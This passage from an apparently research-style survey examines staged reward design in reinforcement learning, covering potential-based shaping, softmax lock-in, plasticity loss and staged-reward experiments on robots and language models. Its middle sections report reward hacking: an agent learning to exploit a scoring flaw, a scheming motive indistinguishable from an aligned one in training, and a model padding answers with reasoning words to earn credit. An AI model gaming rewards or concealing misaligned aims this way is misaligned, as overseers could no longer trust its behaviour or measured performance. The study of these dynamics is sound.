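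The order of the images began to matter when training was shorter. On CIFAR100, starting with easy images did not help in runs of 17,600 steps (about 50 epochs), but it helped in runs of 1,760 steps and helped more in runs of 352 steps (about one epoch). In the shortest runs, even the random-order control beat ordinary training.

Easy-first training also helped when Wu and colleagues mislabelled between 20% and 80% of the images. But with 20% or 60% wrong labels, the best schedules never reached the mislabelled images. They helped by excluding bad data, which a designer could do without staging. Staged rewards would bring this benefit if the fine reward were less reliable than the broad one, and only for as long as the designer withheld the fine reward.

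### More weight on what a model learns late

Some researchers try to weaken the natural learning order rather than follow it. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) began by studying sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method whose models often generalise well. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. They analysed a simplified attention model that learns features one at a time, strongest first. In their equations, the method makes the model learn every feature more slowly, but the learning times become more even. They call this a lower simplicity bias and regard it as a key reason for the better generalisation.

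One version of the method takes more than six times as long as AdamW, a standard optimiser, so the researchers looked for a faster way to get the same effect. They briefly trained a small language model and recorded its loss on each example. They then split the examples into two groups and either repeated those in the higher-loss group or added altered versions of them. They tested this while training four language models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems. The largest relative gain in accuracy was 18%, which would raise a score of 50% to 59%.

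A model may learn an example late because the example requires a complex feature, or because it is long or unusual. Repeating late-learned examples also makes them more common, so the gain, like the checkpoint studies, does not separate the effect of simplicity from that of frequency. The gain does show that weakening a model's natural preference can improve its performance on new problems. Weakening it can also do harm, as when simplified Muon led a network to memorise combinations of formats instead of finding their common structure. Whether to strengthen or weaken this preference depends on whether the features learned late also hold for new data.

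### When a coarse stage helps

What a network has learned by the end of the coarse stage is a better guide to success than the length of the stage alone. Blur did lasting damage when it took up the first 40 to 60 epochs of runs lasting 200 to 220, or about 20–27% of training, but Wang and colleagues' medium filter took up 75% and lowered performance by 0.1 points. Stretcu and colleagues ended the coarse stage while accuracy was still improving, and Kleinman and colleagues' networks recovered if the task changed before they had learned many patterns. A designer who waits for perfect performance on a broad reward may therefore wait too long, especially if the agent can earn the last part of that reward only by memorising particular cases.

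It also matters whether the first stage removes fine information or only weakens it. An image 8 pixels wide cannot represent ripples that repeat every four pixels of the original. Sinha and colleagues' initial blur reduces such ripples to about 29% of their height in each layer, and the blur then fades, so the network can begin to use them early.

The equation for deep linear networks shows how a weak early signal could speed up later learning. Suppose a fine pattern has strength 1, the network's learned strength for it starts at 0.001, and a coarse first stage lasts 20τ. If that stage leaves the pattern out, the network then takes about 3.5τ to learn half of it. If the stage includes the pattern at a tenth of its strength, the learned strength grows to about 0.036, and the network then takes only about 1.65τ to reach half. By this reasoning, a designer should give the fine reward a small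 weight from the start rather than introduce it later. The calculation ignores competition between patterns, and none of these experiments compared the two approaches directly.

The computing budget matters because most of the reliable benefits are savings in computation. EfficientTrain raised DeiT-Small's accuracy by 0.9 points with 100 epochs of training, but by only 0.1 points with 300 epochs. Low-frequency images save time because they are smaller. A broad reward does not shrink an agent's observations or reduce the computation each update needs. A staged reward therefore has to save effort in another way, such as by giving the agent more successes to learn from.

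## What an early reward leaves behind

The sculpting picture holds only if the first stage of reward leaves something in the agent that later stages can build on. In some agents, an early reward leaves only a set of starting values, which later training can overwrite completely. In others, it leaves a policy that rarely explores, or a network that has become worse at learning.

### Extra reward that keeps the best policy the same

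Reward shaping can accidentally change the task. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away. It rode in circles around its starting point. In a simpler version from the slides, the agent loses 1 point for every step, gains 3 for each step towards the goal, and gains 100 for reaching it. A step forward and a step back together gain 1 point, so the agent scores more by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

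Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1 and a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the shaping reward is 3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back. These cancel, so going back and forth again loses 2 points, as it did without shaping.

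To see why the best policy never changes, let Q*(s, a) be the highest total future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

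This is the same equation for the shaped reward r + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some environments.

Most staged rewards do not have this form. A designer who replaces a broad reward with a more exact one usually intends to change which policy is best, so the theorem does not apply to what the agent learned in the first stage.

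### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The theorem concerns the best policy, not the path by which an agent reaches it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), worked out the effect on learning for agents that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of Q*. After each step, such an agent makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

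where α is the learning rate. Compare an agent that receives the shaping reward with one that receives no shaping but has Φ(s) added to its starting values. In the second agent's update, the added values contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the bracket, which is exactly what the first agent receives as extra reward. Given the same experiences, both make the same corrections throughout training. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so the two agents also behave alike.

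Potential-based shaping is therefore a starting point that training can overwrite. Under standard conditions, which include trying every action repeatedly, a table of Q-values converges to the correct values wherever it starts. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two agents must have the same experiences. For tables, this requirement is less restrictive than it seems, since after the same experiences both agents have the same chance of taking each action next, so on average they gather the same kind of data.

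The initial values still affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora notes that when they are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Even a perfect potential, where Φ(s) is the true optimal value of each state, may not help. It gives the best actions a shaped value of zero and all others a negative one, so an agent whose estimates start at zero cannot distinguish a good action it has tried from a bad one it has not. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends starting slightly below zero, so that the first good action the agent finds has a higher estimate than the untried ones.

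Removing the shaping partway through training can temporarily make the agent avoid the states that shaping had guided it towards. By the same equations, a fully trained shaped agent has the values Q* − Φ. These rank the actions correctly, but once the extra reward stops, they undervalue high-potential states relative to low-potential ones. The next few updates therefore make actions that lead to high-potential states look worse. The designer can prevent this by adding Φ to the value table when the shaping stops, or by leaving the shaping in place.

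With a network, the equivalence still holds if the designer adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term, because each update then has the same error. It fails if the designer trains the network to produce Φ before the task begins, because that training changes weights and features that all states share. Updates for one state then alter the estimates for others, and learning is no longer guaranteed to reach the correct values from any starting point. A first stage of reward is more like this pre-training than like a fixed term.

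### Why the likelier of two good actions wins

Methods that train a policy directly on reward can depend strongly on what the agent already tends to do. In a 2026 post, the alignment research group Geodesic illustrates this with a softmax policy, which gives each action a score θ and chooses action a with probability

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ exp(θ_b),

where the sum is over all actions b. Training on the average reward r̄ changes the scores at the rate

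dθₐ/dt = π(a)(rₐ − r̄).

The bracketed term is the action's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The factor π(a) appears because an agent learns about an action only by taking it.

If two actions earn the same high reward and a third earns less, the two good actions always have equal advantages. The more likely one still gains probability faster because the agent takes it more often, which makes it even more likely. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic, and it is a simple form of lock-in. For example, if two actions that each earn 1 start with probabilities of 6% and 4%, and a third earns 0, the equations give the first action 91% and the second less than 8% by the time the third has fallen to 1%.

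Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so chance can determine which action comes to dominate, even when the two start out equally likely. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point ended with very different policies. The differences were smaller with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

When the rewards differ, the agent eventually learns the action with the higher reward. In Geodesic's example, an agent can attempt a task faithfully for an average reward of 0.8, or exploit a flaw in the scoring for a reward of 1. When both actions started out equally likely, the agent learned the exploit. When the exploit started out rare enough, the agent learned the faithful solution, but further training would still have moved it to the exploit.

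The delay can be long. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that this kind of training always reaches the best action, then tested it on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps. With the 5% and 1% swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to get away from it.

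Even eventual success depends on each action having its own score. In a network, actions share weights, so raising one action's score can lower another's. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives an example with shared features where, from some starting weights, the best action stays less than 5% as likely as another action, however long training continues. In such a case, an early reward could permanently block later refinement.

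### Motives that earn the same reward

Geodesic applies the same equations to an agent's motives. In its model, an ineffective motive usually leads to failure at the task, an aligned one usually leads to success, and a misaligned one leads to success just as often in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. The reward depends only on what the agent does, so the aligned and misaligned motives earn the same reward. Whichever of the two is more likely at the start comes to dominate. In the simulations, the success rate during training followed the same curve whatever the initial mix of motives, so a designer could not have told from that curve which motive was becoming dominant.

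A later reward can correct this only if it covers situations where the motives lead to different actions. Geodesic mentions that the aligned motive might win without such a correction. If a scheming agent sometimes gives up reward by acting on its real aims, its motive earns slightly less on average, so the aligned motive can grow stronger even if it starts out weak.

Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models. Studies of trained language models fit the idea that reinforcement learning preserves much of what came before it, but they do not test why this happens. *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on new tasks and finds that models forget less under reinforcement learning, even when they learn the new task equally well. It attributes this to reinforcement learning favouring, among the many policies that solve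 the task, those closest to the starting policy. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks quirks that the Tülu 3 language models picked up in supervised training. The quirks generally persisted through two later training stages, one based on preferences and the other on checked answers, though they sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker in ways the researchers could not predict.

### A worked example with two stages

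The softmax equations also give a rough estimate of how long refinement takes after a first stage. The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that a broad first reward has left an agent with two actions, a crude one and a finer one, and that the finer one has probability p. The second reward is 1 for the finer action and 0 for the crude one. The equations then reduce to

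dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

For comparison, the last column of the table shows how long supervised training on examples of the finer action would take with the same softmax policy.

| Probability of the finer action after stage one | Time to reach one half, from reward | Time to reach one half, from examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 4.0 |

When p is small, refinement through reward takes roughly 1/(2p), so it takes about ten times longer if the finer action is ten times rarer. The equation for supervised training has one fewer factor of p, because the examples contain the finer action whether or not the agent would have tried it. An early reward that makes the alternatives rare therefore slows later refinement, and a few demonstrations may be an easy remedy.

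The same equation also describes how the finer action became rare. If the first reward had been 1 for the crude action and 0 for the finer one, p would have fallen from one half to 0.1% in 506 units of time, exactly as long as its recovery takes. In the kernel regime, by contrast, a network that learns something quickly also unlearns it quickly.

Slow change also protects an agent from exploits. With rewards of 1 for an exploit and 0.8 for faithful work, the policy changes at a fifth of the speed, so an exploit with a probability of 0.1% takes about 2,500 units of time to reach one half. The same equation applies to improvements the designer wants and flaws the designer has missed, so a policy with little variety is slow to adopt either.

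An entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for choosing actions less predictably, can keep alternatives available. Mei and colleagues showed that with a bonus of strength τ, the probability of each action settles in proportion to exp(r/τ), where r is the action's reward. Actions with equal rewards therefore end up equally likely, so a first stage with this bonus would leave two such actions at about 50% each, instead of the 91% and 8% in the earlier example. Mei and colleagues also proved that using the bonus for long enough and then switching it off removes the harmful dependence on the starting policy. If the bonus is weak, however, the first stage may have to be very long.

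These calculations use exact gradients. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that a softmax agent learning from one sampled action at a time also eventually reaches the best action, because no action's probability can shrink faster than about 1/t. The proof assumes unlimited training, so it does not cover a short second stage.

### Overfitting to the first experiences

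In the softmax model, refinement is slow because the agent rarely tries the better action. A network can also fail to learn from good data it already has. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a soft actor-critic agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one version, they collected 100 data points, trained the agent on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

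Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, so they also tested a milder case. An agent that made nine updates for every step in the environment performed badly. When they gave its stored experiences to a new agent with fresh weights, the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. This showed that the data was good enough, and that the first agent did badly because of what early training had done to its network.

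As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part or all of the network to random weights while keeping the stored experiences. Resets raised typical scores by 26% on Atari games. On simulated robots, they raised scores by 31% for agents that received the robot's exact state and 34% for agents that worked from images. Resets helped most when agents reused their data heavily, more than doubling the scores of soft actor-critic agents at 32 updates per step. They brought no major benefit on tasks where the original agent already succeeded, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

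This fits poorly with the sculpting picture, because the agents improved when the experimenters reset part of the network that early training had produced. The agents benefited from their stored experience rather than from the network's learned weights. On Atari, though, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, which suggests that the features in the earlier layers were worth keeping. The reward never changed in these experiments. If it changed between stages, the stored experiences would carry the first stage's rewards, and the designer would have to recalculate them before a reset agent could learn the second task.

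### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn something new. This differs from forgetting, which means losing what it has already learned. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

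Experience with other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but later it slowed their learning. The decline began after the first cycle in models with 5 and 12 million parameters and after the seventh in a model with 83 million. All models of up to 314 million parameters eventually declined. The delay grew more slowly than model size, so size alone is unlikely to prevent the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found some loss of plasticity in models trained on a constant mixture of languages, so the loss can occur without a change of task.

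How a designer switches from one reward to the next may matter as much as the amount of earlier training. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) note that most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly. They instead changed the task in small steps, for example by replacing a growing share of the old training examples with new ones. On four supervised benchmarks of images and artificial text, the networks kept their plasticity for longer. Liu and Mou argue that a small change in the task moves a good solution only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor one. A designer could copy this by gradually increasing the weight of the second reward, but the experiments did not involve rewards.

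The variety of an agent's behaviour may also affect its plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied proximal policy optimization, a common way of training policies directly on reward. They found that the spread of the policy's random actions significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses. How much an agent explores in the first stage could therefore influence both which actions it later tries and how well it learns from them.

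### How long a starting point lasts

Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so it matters how long starting weights keep affecting a network. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* measures this for image classifiers by varying the size of their random starting weights. Under stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate, accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, even though every network had fitted at least 99.5% of its training data. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs made almost no difference.

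Other training methods removed most or all of this dependence. With Adam and two similar optimisers, the range shrank to between 4 and 5 percentage points. A standard recipe for gradient descent, with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images, reduced the range to zero and gave the best accuracy, 94.2%.

In a network with just two weights, a and b, and output abx, forgetting can depend on the training method as well as on training time. Ordinary gradient descent in very small steps never changes the difference a² − b², so the network keeps a trace of its starting weights however long it trains. With weight decay of strength λ, the difference shrinks as exp(−2λt), where t is training time. When λt reaches 0.94, 15% of the difference remains, and at 4.7 less than 0.01% does. The image classifiers followed a similar pattern, with the starting weights still changing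 accuracy by up to 17.4 points when λt was 0.94, but by less than 1 point when it was 4.7.

A designer could use these settings to make a second stage depend less on the first. But learned behaviour may be harder to erase than random starting weights, as the lasting damage from early training on blurred photographs suggests. Strong forgetting would also erase the good results of the first stage along with the bad.

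## Experiments that change the reward in stages

Changing the reward partway through training is the most direct test of the idea that staged rewards can shape coarse behaviour first and fine detail later. Several teams have tried this on simulated robots and language models, and it often helped. The gains seem to come mainly from better exploration. None of the teams measured the frequency or complexity of an agent's policy or value function as the reward changed, so no result shows that the network's preference for simple functions caused the gains.

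### The task first, then the manner

Robot designers usually want a machine to do a task and to do it in a certain way, such as smoothly or with little energy. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, wrote such a reward as

r = r_b + w × r_c,

where the base reward r_b pays for the task, the constraint reward r_c pays for the manner, and w sets the weight of the manner. Their agents trained on r_b alone and then on the full reward, while baseline agents trained on the full reward from the start. The tests covered 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots, with r_c penalising large actions. Each run lasted 2 million steps, with four runs per setting.

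Both learning methods, soft actor-critic and the similar TD3, train a policy to choose actions that a value network scores highly. The reward switched automatically to the next stage once the value network's estimate for the policy's actions had stayed above 50 points for 20,000 steps. In effect, this tests whether the predicted reward is high enough, although Freitag and colleagues describe it as a test of how well the policy fits the value network. Agents that failed to learn the task often never switched.

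A later version of the paper, by Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), lists the scores for every task. The table shows four of them for w = 1, with standard deviations.

| Task | TD3, full reward throughout | TD3, staged | Soft actor-critic, full reward throughout | Soft actor-critic, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | −80 ± 1 | 561 ± 74 | −118 ± 2 | 630 ± 55 |
| Run on two legs | −61 ± 5 | 202 ± 126 | −103 ± 42 | 196 ± 45 |
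| Catch a ball in a cup | 867 ± 34 | 439 ± 760 | 407 ± 781 | 853 ± 19 |
| Swim like a fish | −801 ± 111 | −830 ± 135 | −65 ± 119 | −262 ± 296 |

On the spinning task, the TD3 baseline apparently learned to keep still, which satisfied the constraint without accomplishing the task. It lost about 80 points per episode, which is what the scoring formula would deduct just for the random noise that TD3 adds to every action during training.

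The 2025 version describes the staged agents as equal to or better than the baselines in almost all cases, but its tables are less favourable. Across two learning methods, two weights and 15 tasks, the staged agents had the higher average in 36 of 60 comparisons and the baselines in 23. Only the spinning and running tasks showed gains with non-overlapping standard deviations. On the swimming task, no soft actor-critic run reached the second stage, so those agents never trained with the penalty.

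Staging may have helped here by working against the preference for simple functions. Keeping still is about the simplest policy a network can compute, because the output is the same in every state, and it earns the constraint reward immediately. Without that reward in the first stage, the agent had to learn a more complex behaviour to earn any reward. The second stage could then refine this behaviour without erasing it, because the full reward still included the base reward.

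Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested how much weight the reward must keep on the task. They weighted the task by 1 − w and the manner by w, with three runs per setting. On four tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, staging raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% when w was 0.25. When w was 0.75, success fell to nearly zero with or without staging. The first stage was the same for every w, so the staged agents had apparently learned the task and then lost the ability to do it when the later reward gave the task only a quarter of the weight.

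The timing of the switch mattered less. On five tasks, switching after 500,000 or 1 million steps worked about as well as switching automatically. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse, but still better than using the full reward throughout. Changing the reward abruptly worked nearly as well as changing it gradually. Freitag and colleagues had expected this, because the old reward is part of the new one and the two should push the weights in partly similar directions.

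Staging is harder when a later stage requires the agent to undo what it learned earlier. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes two robots that learn to grasp an object together, lift it, carry it to a goal and set it down. Lowering the object conflicts with the lifting they learned before, and their progress tended to reverse at that point. In the training run the paper describes, a schedule that automatically raised the reward for an earlier stage got the policy past this bottleneck. More stages also do not guarantee a better result. Freitag and colleagues cite a study of self-driving trucks by Pathare and colleagues that found a three-stage reward largely ineffective.

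### From sparse to dense reward

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) based the reward schedule in *From Sparse to Dense* on toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They also cite Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that first explored a maze without food later did better than rats that had received food from the start. The agent receives the sparse reward only when it reaches the goal. The dense reward adds potential-based shaping at every step, calculated from the distance to the goal.

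They compared this order with the reverse order and with each reward alone, using at least six runs per setting. They switched rewards after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training. The table gives the average score for the best of these three switch times.

| Task | Sparse, then dense | Dense, then sparse | Dense only | Sparse only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 94.2 | 0 | 64.2 | 0 |
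| Move a cart and pole to a goal | 14.6 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Land a spacecraft | 168.9 | 142.4 | 139.7 | 142.5 |
| Reach the first goal in a cross-shaped maze | 81.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 64.9 |
| Find a goal in a cluttered playroom | 25.8 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 |

Sparse-to-dense training performed best on every task, but its result is the best of three switch times, which gives it an advantage over the constant rewards. With the robot arm, the two earlier switches scored 65.5 and 65.7, about the same as dense reward alone. The maze and the playroom give stronger evidence for sparse-to-dense training, because all three switch times beat dense reward alone. Park and colleagues conclude that the best time to switch is within the first third of training, but they tested no later time.

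The two orders also received unequal amounts of dense reward. Sparse-to-dense agents had it for at least three quarters of training, and dense-to-sparse agents had it for at most one quarter. The robot arm never succeeded on sparse reward alone, so the dense-to-sparse order may have scored zero because the dense reward ended too soon. A fairer test would give both orders the dense reward for half of training.

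It is unclear which of these stages counts as broad in the sculpting picture. The sparse reward is broad in that it leaves the agent free to reach the goal in any way, but as a function of the agent's position it is a narrow spike, which contains high frequencies. The dense reward gives the agent much more guidance at each step, but it varies smoothly because it depends on the distance to the goal. A designer who took "broad" to mean smooth would start with the dense reward, and that order did worse in these experiments.

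Even the smoothness of the reward does not determine what the network has to learn, because shaping subtracts the potential from the values. If distance to the goal explains the broad shape of the true values, the dense reward removes that part and the network has to learn the remaining detail. Whether the remaining function is simpler depends on the task, and Park and colleagues did not measure this.

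These experiments suggest that staged rewards help through exploration. In the playroom, agents that started with sparse reward took more varied paths than agents trained only with dense reward, which headed more directly for the goal. The robot arm probably received almost no reward in its first stage, yet it did best when that stage was longest. It trained with soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for unpredictable actions, so the first stage may have helped mainly by giving the arm time to try varied movements.

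Park and colleagues also measured sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights shift slightly in the worst direction. Networks with low sharpness often perform better on new data. On the landing task, sharpness averaged 7.5 for the best sparse-to-dense agents and 8.7 for those with dense reward alone, a small gap compared with the spread between runs. On the robot arm task, the sparse-reward agents that never succeeded had the lowest sharpness. Sharpness measures how the loss changes with the weights, so it does not show how complex the policy is as a function of the agent's observations.

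### Rewards that suit different levels of skill

In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward cannot be judged without considering the agent's current skill. They treat each candidate reward, such as one written by a language model, as a hypothesis to test. They copy a partly trained agent, train each copy briefly on a different reward, and compare the copies on the real task.

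On a simulated task in which a robot arm manipulates a cabinet, no reward reliably outperformed the others at step 500, because the agent was too unskilled for the differences to matter. One reward was reliably best at step 1,000 in longer trials and at step 1,500 in shorter ones. A designer who tested a refined reward early in training might therefore reject it, even if it would suit the same agent later.

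They then trained agents with a short warm-up on a dense reward, followed by a reward closer to the real task. The scores measure success on the task, averaged over eight runs.

| Schedule | Peak score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Short warm-up, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

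The extra training in the second row matches the amount used to compare rewards. It closed most of the gap in peak scores, but the agents that received it did not keep their gains. The short warm-up beat the task reward in five of the eight paired runs, and the difference in average peak score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The difference in final scores is proportionally much larger, though even the staged agents had lost more than half of their peak performance by the end.

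The dense reward was not enough by itself, since agents trained on it throughout peaked at only 0.013 in five runs. The two rewards also differed in size, which can disrupt training, but rescaling the task reward to match the dense one raised the task reward's peak score only to 0.235.

The benefit of the warm-up varied with the task and the set of rewards. On a ball-balancing task, every schedule reached the maximum score, so a warm-up was unnecessary. On a cube-stacking task, every schedule failed. On the cabinet task, Wu and colleagues tested the same warm-up with two sets of rewards written by language models. It raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with the other. They therefore present their method as a way to decide whether to stage the reward, and do not recommend one schedule for every task.

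### Easy criteria first in language models

Developers of language models can reward partial success early and only correct answers later. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists two such methods. DELTA-Code first rewards a program for the share of tests it passes, then only for passing all of them. SRL first rewards similarity to an expert's actions, then only the final outcome. Both go from dense to sparse reward, the order that did worse for Park and colleagues' agents. A language model that never solves a problem may need partial credit before it can learn from a reward for correct answers alone.

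*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared both orders by training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems. A "hard" reward gave credit for a correct answer and a little for the right format. A "continuous" reward also gave credit for near misses, confident wording, signs of reasoning, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. Two scheduled versions used one reward for the first 50 of 200 training steps, then shifted gradually to the other by step 150.

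The hard reward led to 40% accuracy and the continuous reward to 28%. Both schedules reached 33%, so there was no sign that the order mattered. With one run per reward and 100 test problems, the 7-point gap between the hard and scheduled rewards could be due to chance. According to the abstract, the schedules improved stability and speed over both constant rewards, but by Sahoo's own measure the continuous-to-hard schedule was the least stable of the four.

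The continuous reward also gave the model easier ways to score. The model quickly raised its score for confident wording, but its correctness improved little. Sahoo warns that a model could earn credit for reasoning by inserting words such as "first" and "second" without reasoning any better. Such a broad early reward may teach a model to make its answers look good, and a later reward for correctness would then have to work against that habit.

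In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show how partial credit can stop a model from improving. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in each response. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only when the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while with the all-or-nothing reward it learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards worked well.

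The softmax equation for policies explains the failure. Suppose a model follows the easy instruction in 50% of its responses and the hard one in 2%, independently. Under partial credit, the average reward is 0.26. Responses that follow only the easy instruction earn 0.5 and make up 49% of the total, while fully correct ones earn 1 but make up only 1%, so the score of the easy-only response rises about 16 times as fast as that of the fully correct one. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the easy-only response earns less than the average, so its score falls.

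Shang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, a mediocre response can delay learning of the best one for arbitrarily long if the best one is rare enough at the start. Rewarding only fully correct responses is also risky, because in the example a group of eight responses has only an 8% chance of containing one. For some pairs of instructions, Shang and colleagues found that partial credit quickly taught the model to follow both, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. The reward did not change during these experiments, but an early stage of partial credit would have the same effect for as long as it lasted.

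Some reward designs limit the credit a model can get for meeting easy criteria. *Think Twice* (2025) trains a model to judge other models' answers. It heavily penalises responses in the wrong format and rewards correct judgements only when the format is right, so the model has to learn the format first, even though the reward rule never changes. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) splits hard problems into steps and gives credit only for those before the first mistake. A model that solves the first, second and fourth of four steps gets credit for only the first two.

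*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) changes the reward between stages. The first stage rewards the format, a correct first answer, and an accurate judgement of whether that answer is right. The second stage rewards the model for revising its answer. The stated reason for separating them is that training all the parts together mixes up their learning signals. This is an argument about optimisation, and it does not depend on the first answer being a simpler function than the revision.

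### What produces the gains

A first stage could help by leading the agent to useful experiences that it would otherwise miss. It could also make optimisation easier by moving the weights to a point where the network learns more from the same experiences. To support the sculpting picture, the help would have to come specifically from the network's tendency to learn coarse structure first.

Freitag and colleagues tested what carries over from the first reward stage to the second, with mixed results. In 2024, resetting the network's weights when the reward changed greatly reduced performance on three control tasks, while deleting the stored experience had little effect. In 2025, deleting the experience substantially reduced the performance of a mobile robot that had to steer around obstacles. In 2026, agents with reset networks were unstable at first but recovered to a similar final score,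 in two runs on each of two tasks. The 2026 schedule introduced the second reward gradually, so the reset networks at first trained almost entirely on the task reward again, which may explain the recovery.

Exploration could explain these findings, because an agent can return to successful behaviour using either a trained policy or a record of past successes. The findings don't rule out easier optimisation as another cause, since a trained network also contains features that may help in the next stage.

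In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the learning method did not reuse old experience, so the first stage could help later training only through the agent's networks. The final score was 0.142 when the value network was reset as the reward changed, compared with 0.163 without a reset. This suggests that most of the benefit came through the policy, either because it reached useful states or because of the features it had learned.

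An experimenter could separate these explanations by removing exploration and training new networks on a fixed set of experiences stored with both rewards. Some networks would receive staged rewards and others the full reward throughout. Any advantage of staging would then have to come from optimisation or from the preference for simple functions. Repeating the test with Fourier features, which weaken the preference for low frequencies, would help distinguish the two. The experimenter could also track the frequencies in the value function during training to see whether coarse structure appears in the first stage and detail in the second. Freitag and colleagues' agents already store both rewards for every step, so the first part of this test would need little new data.

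## Is the intended behaviour the one learned first?

A broad early reward may quickly teach a network the wrong coarse behaviour. With aims such as honesty or helpfulness, several rules can earn most of the same reward. A designer who calls such a reward broad is assuming that the intended rule is the simplest one for the network to learn. This assumption is the third premise of the sculpting picture, and a well-known argument for optimism about alignment also depends on it.

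### The case for optimism

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how ordinary training might produce an AI system with the right aims. Networks trained only to predict data often represent a concept like "tree" in a simple way, for example by the activity of one neuron. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises everything about an object that matters to things far away from it. The exact positions of a tree's molecules don't matter at a distance, so the network can ignore them. He gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will also represent human values simply.

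A second stage trains the system on data about what people want. These data are always a proxy for what people value, because they record only what people said or clicked. Wentworth hopes that the learner will score well by using the concept of human values that it already has. The data must be good enough to lead the learner to that concept, but too noisy for it to learn to score better by modelling how people produced the data. He warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gives the second stage a 10–20% chance of working if the first does, and the whole approach a chance of about 10%.

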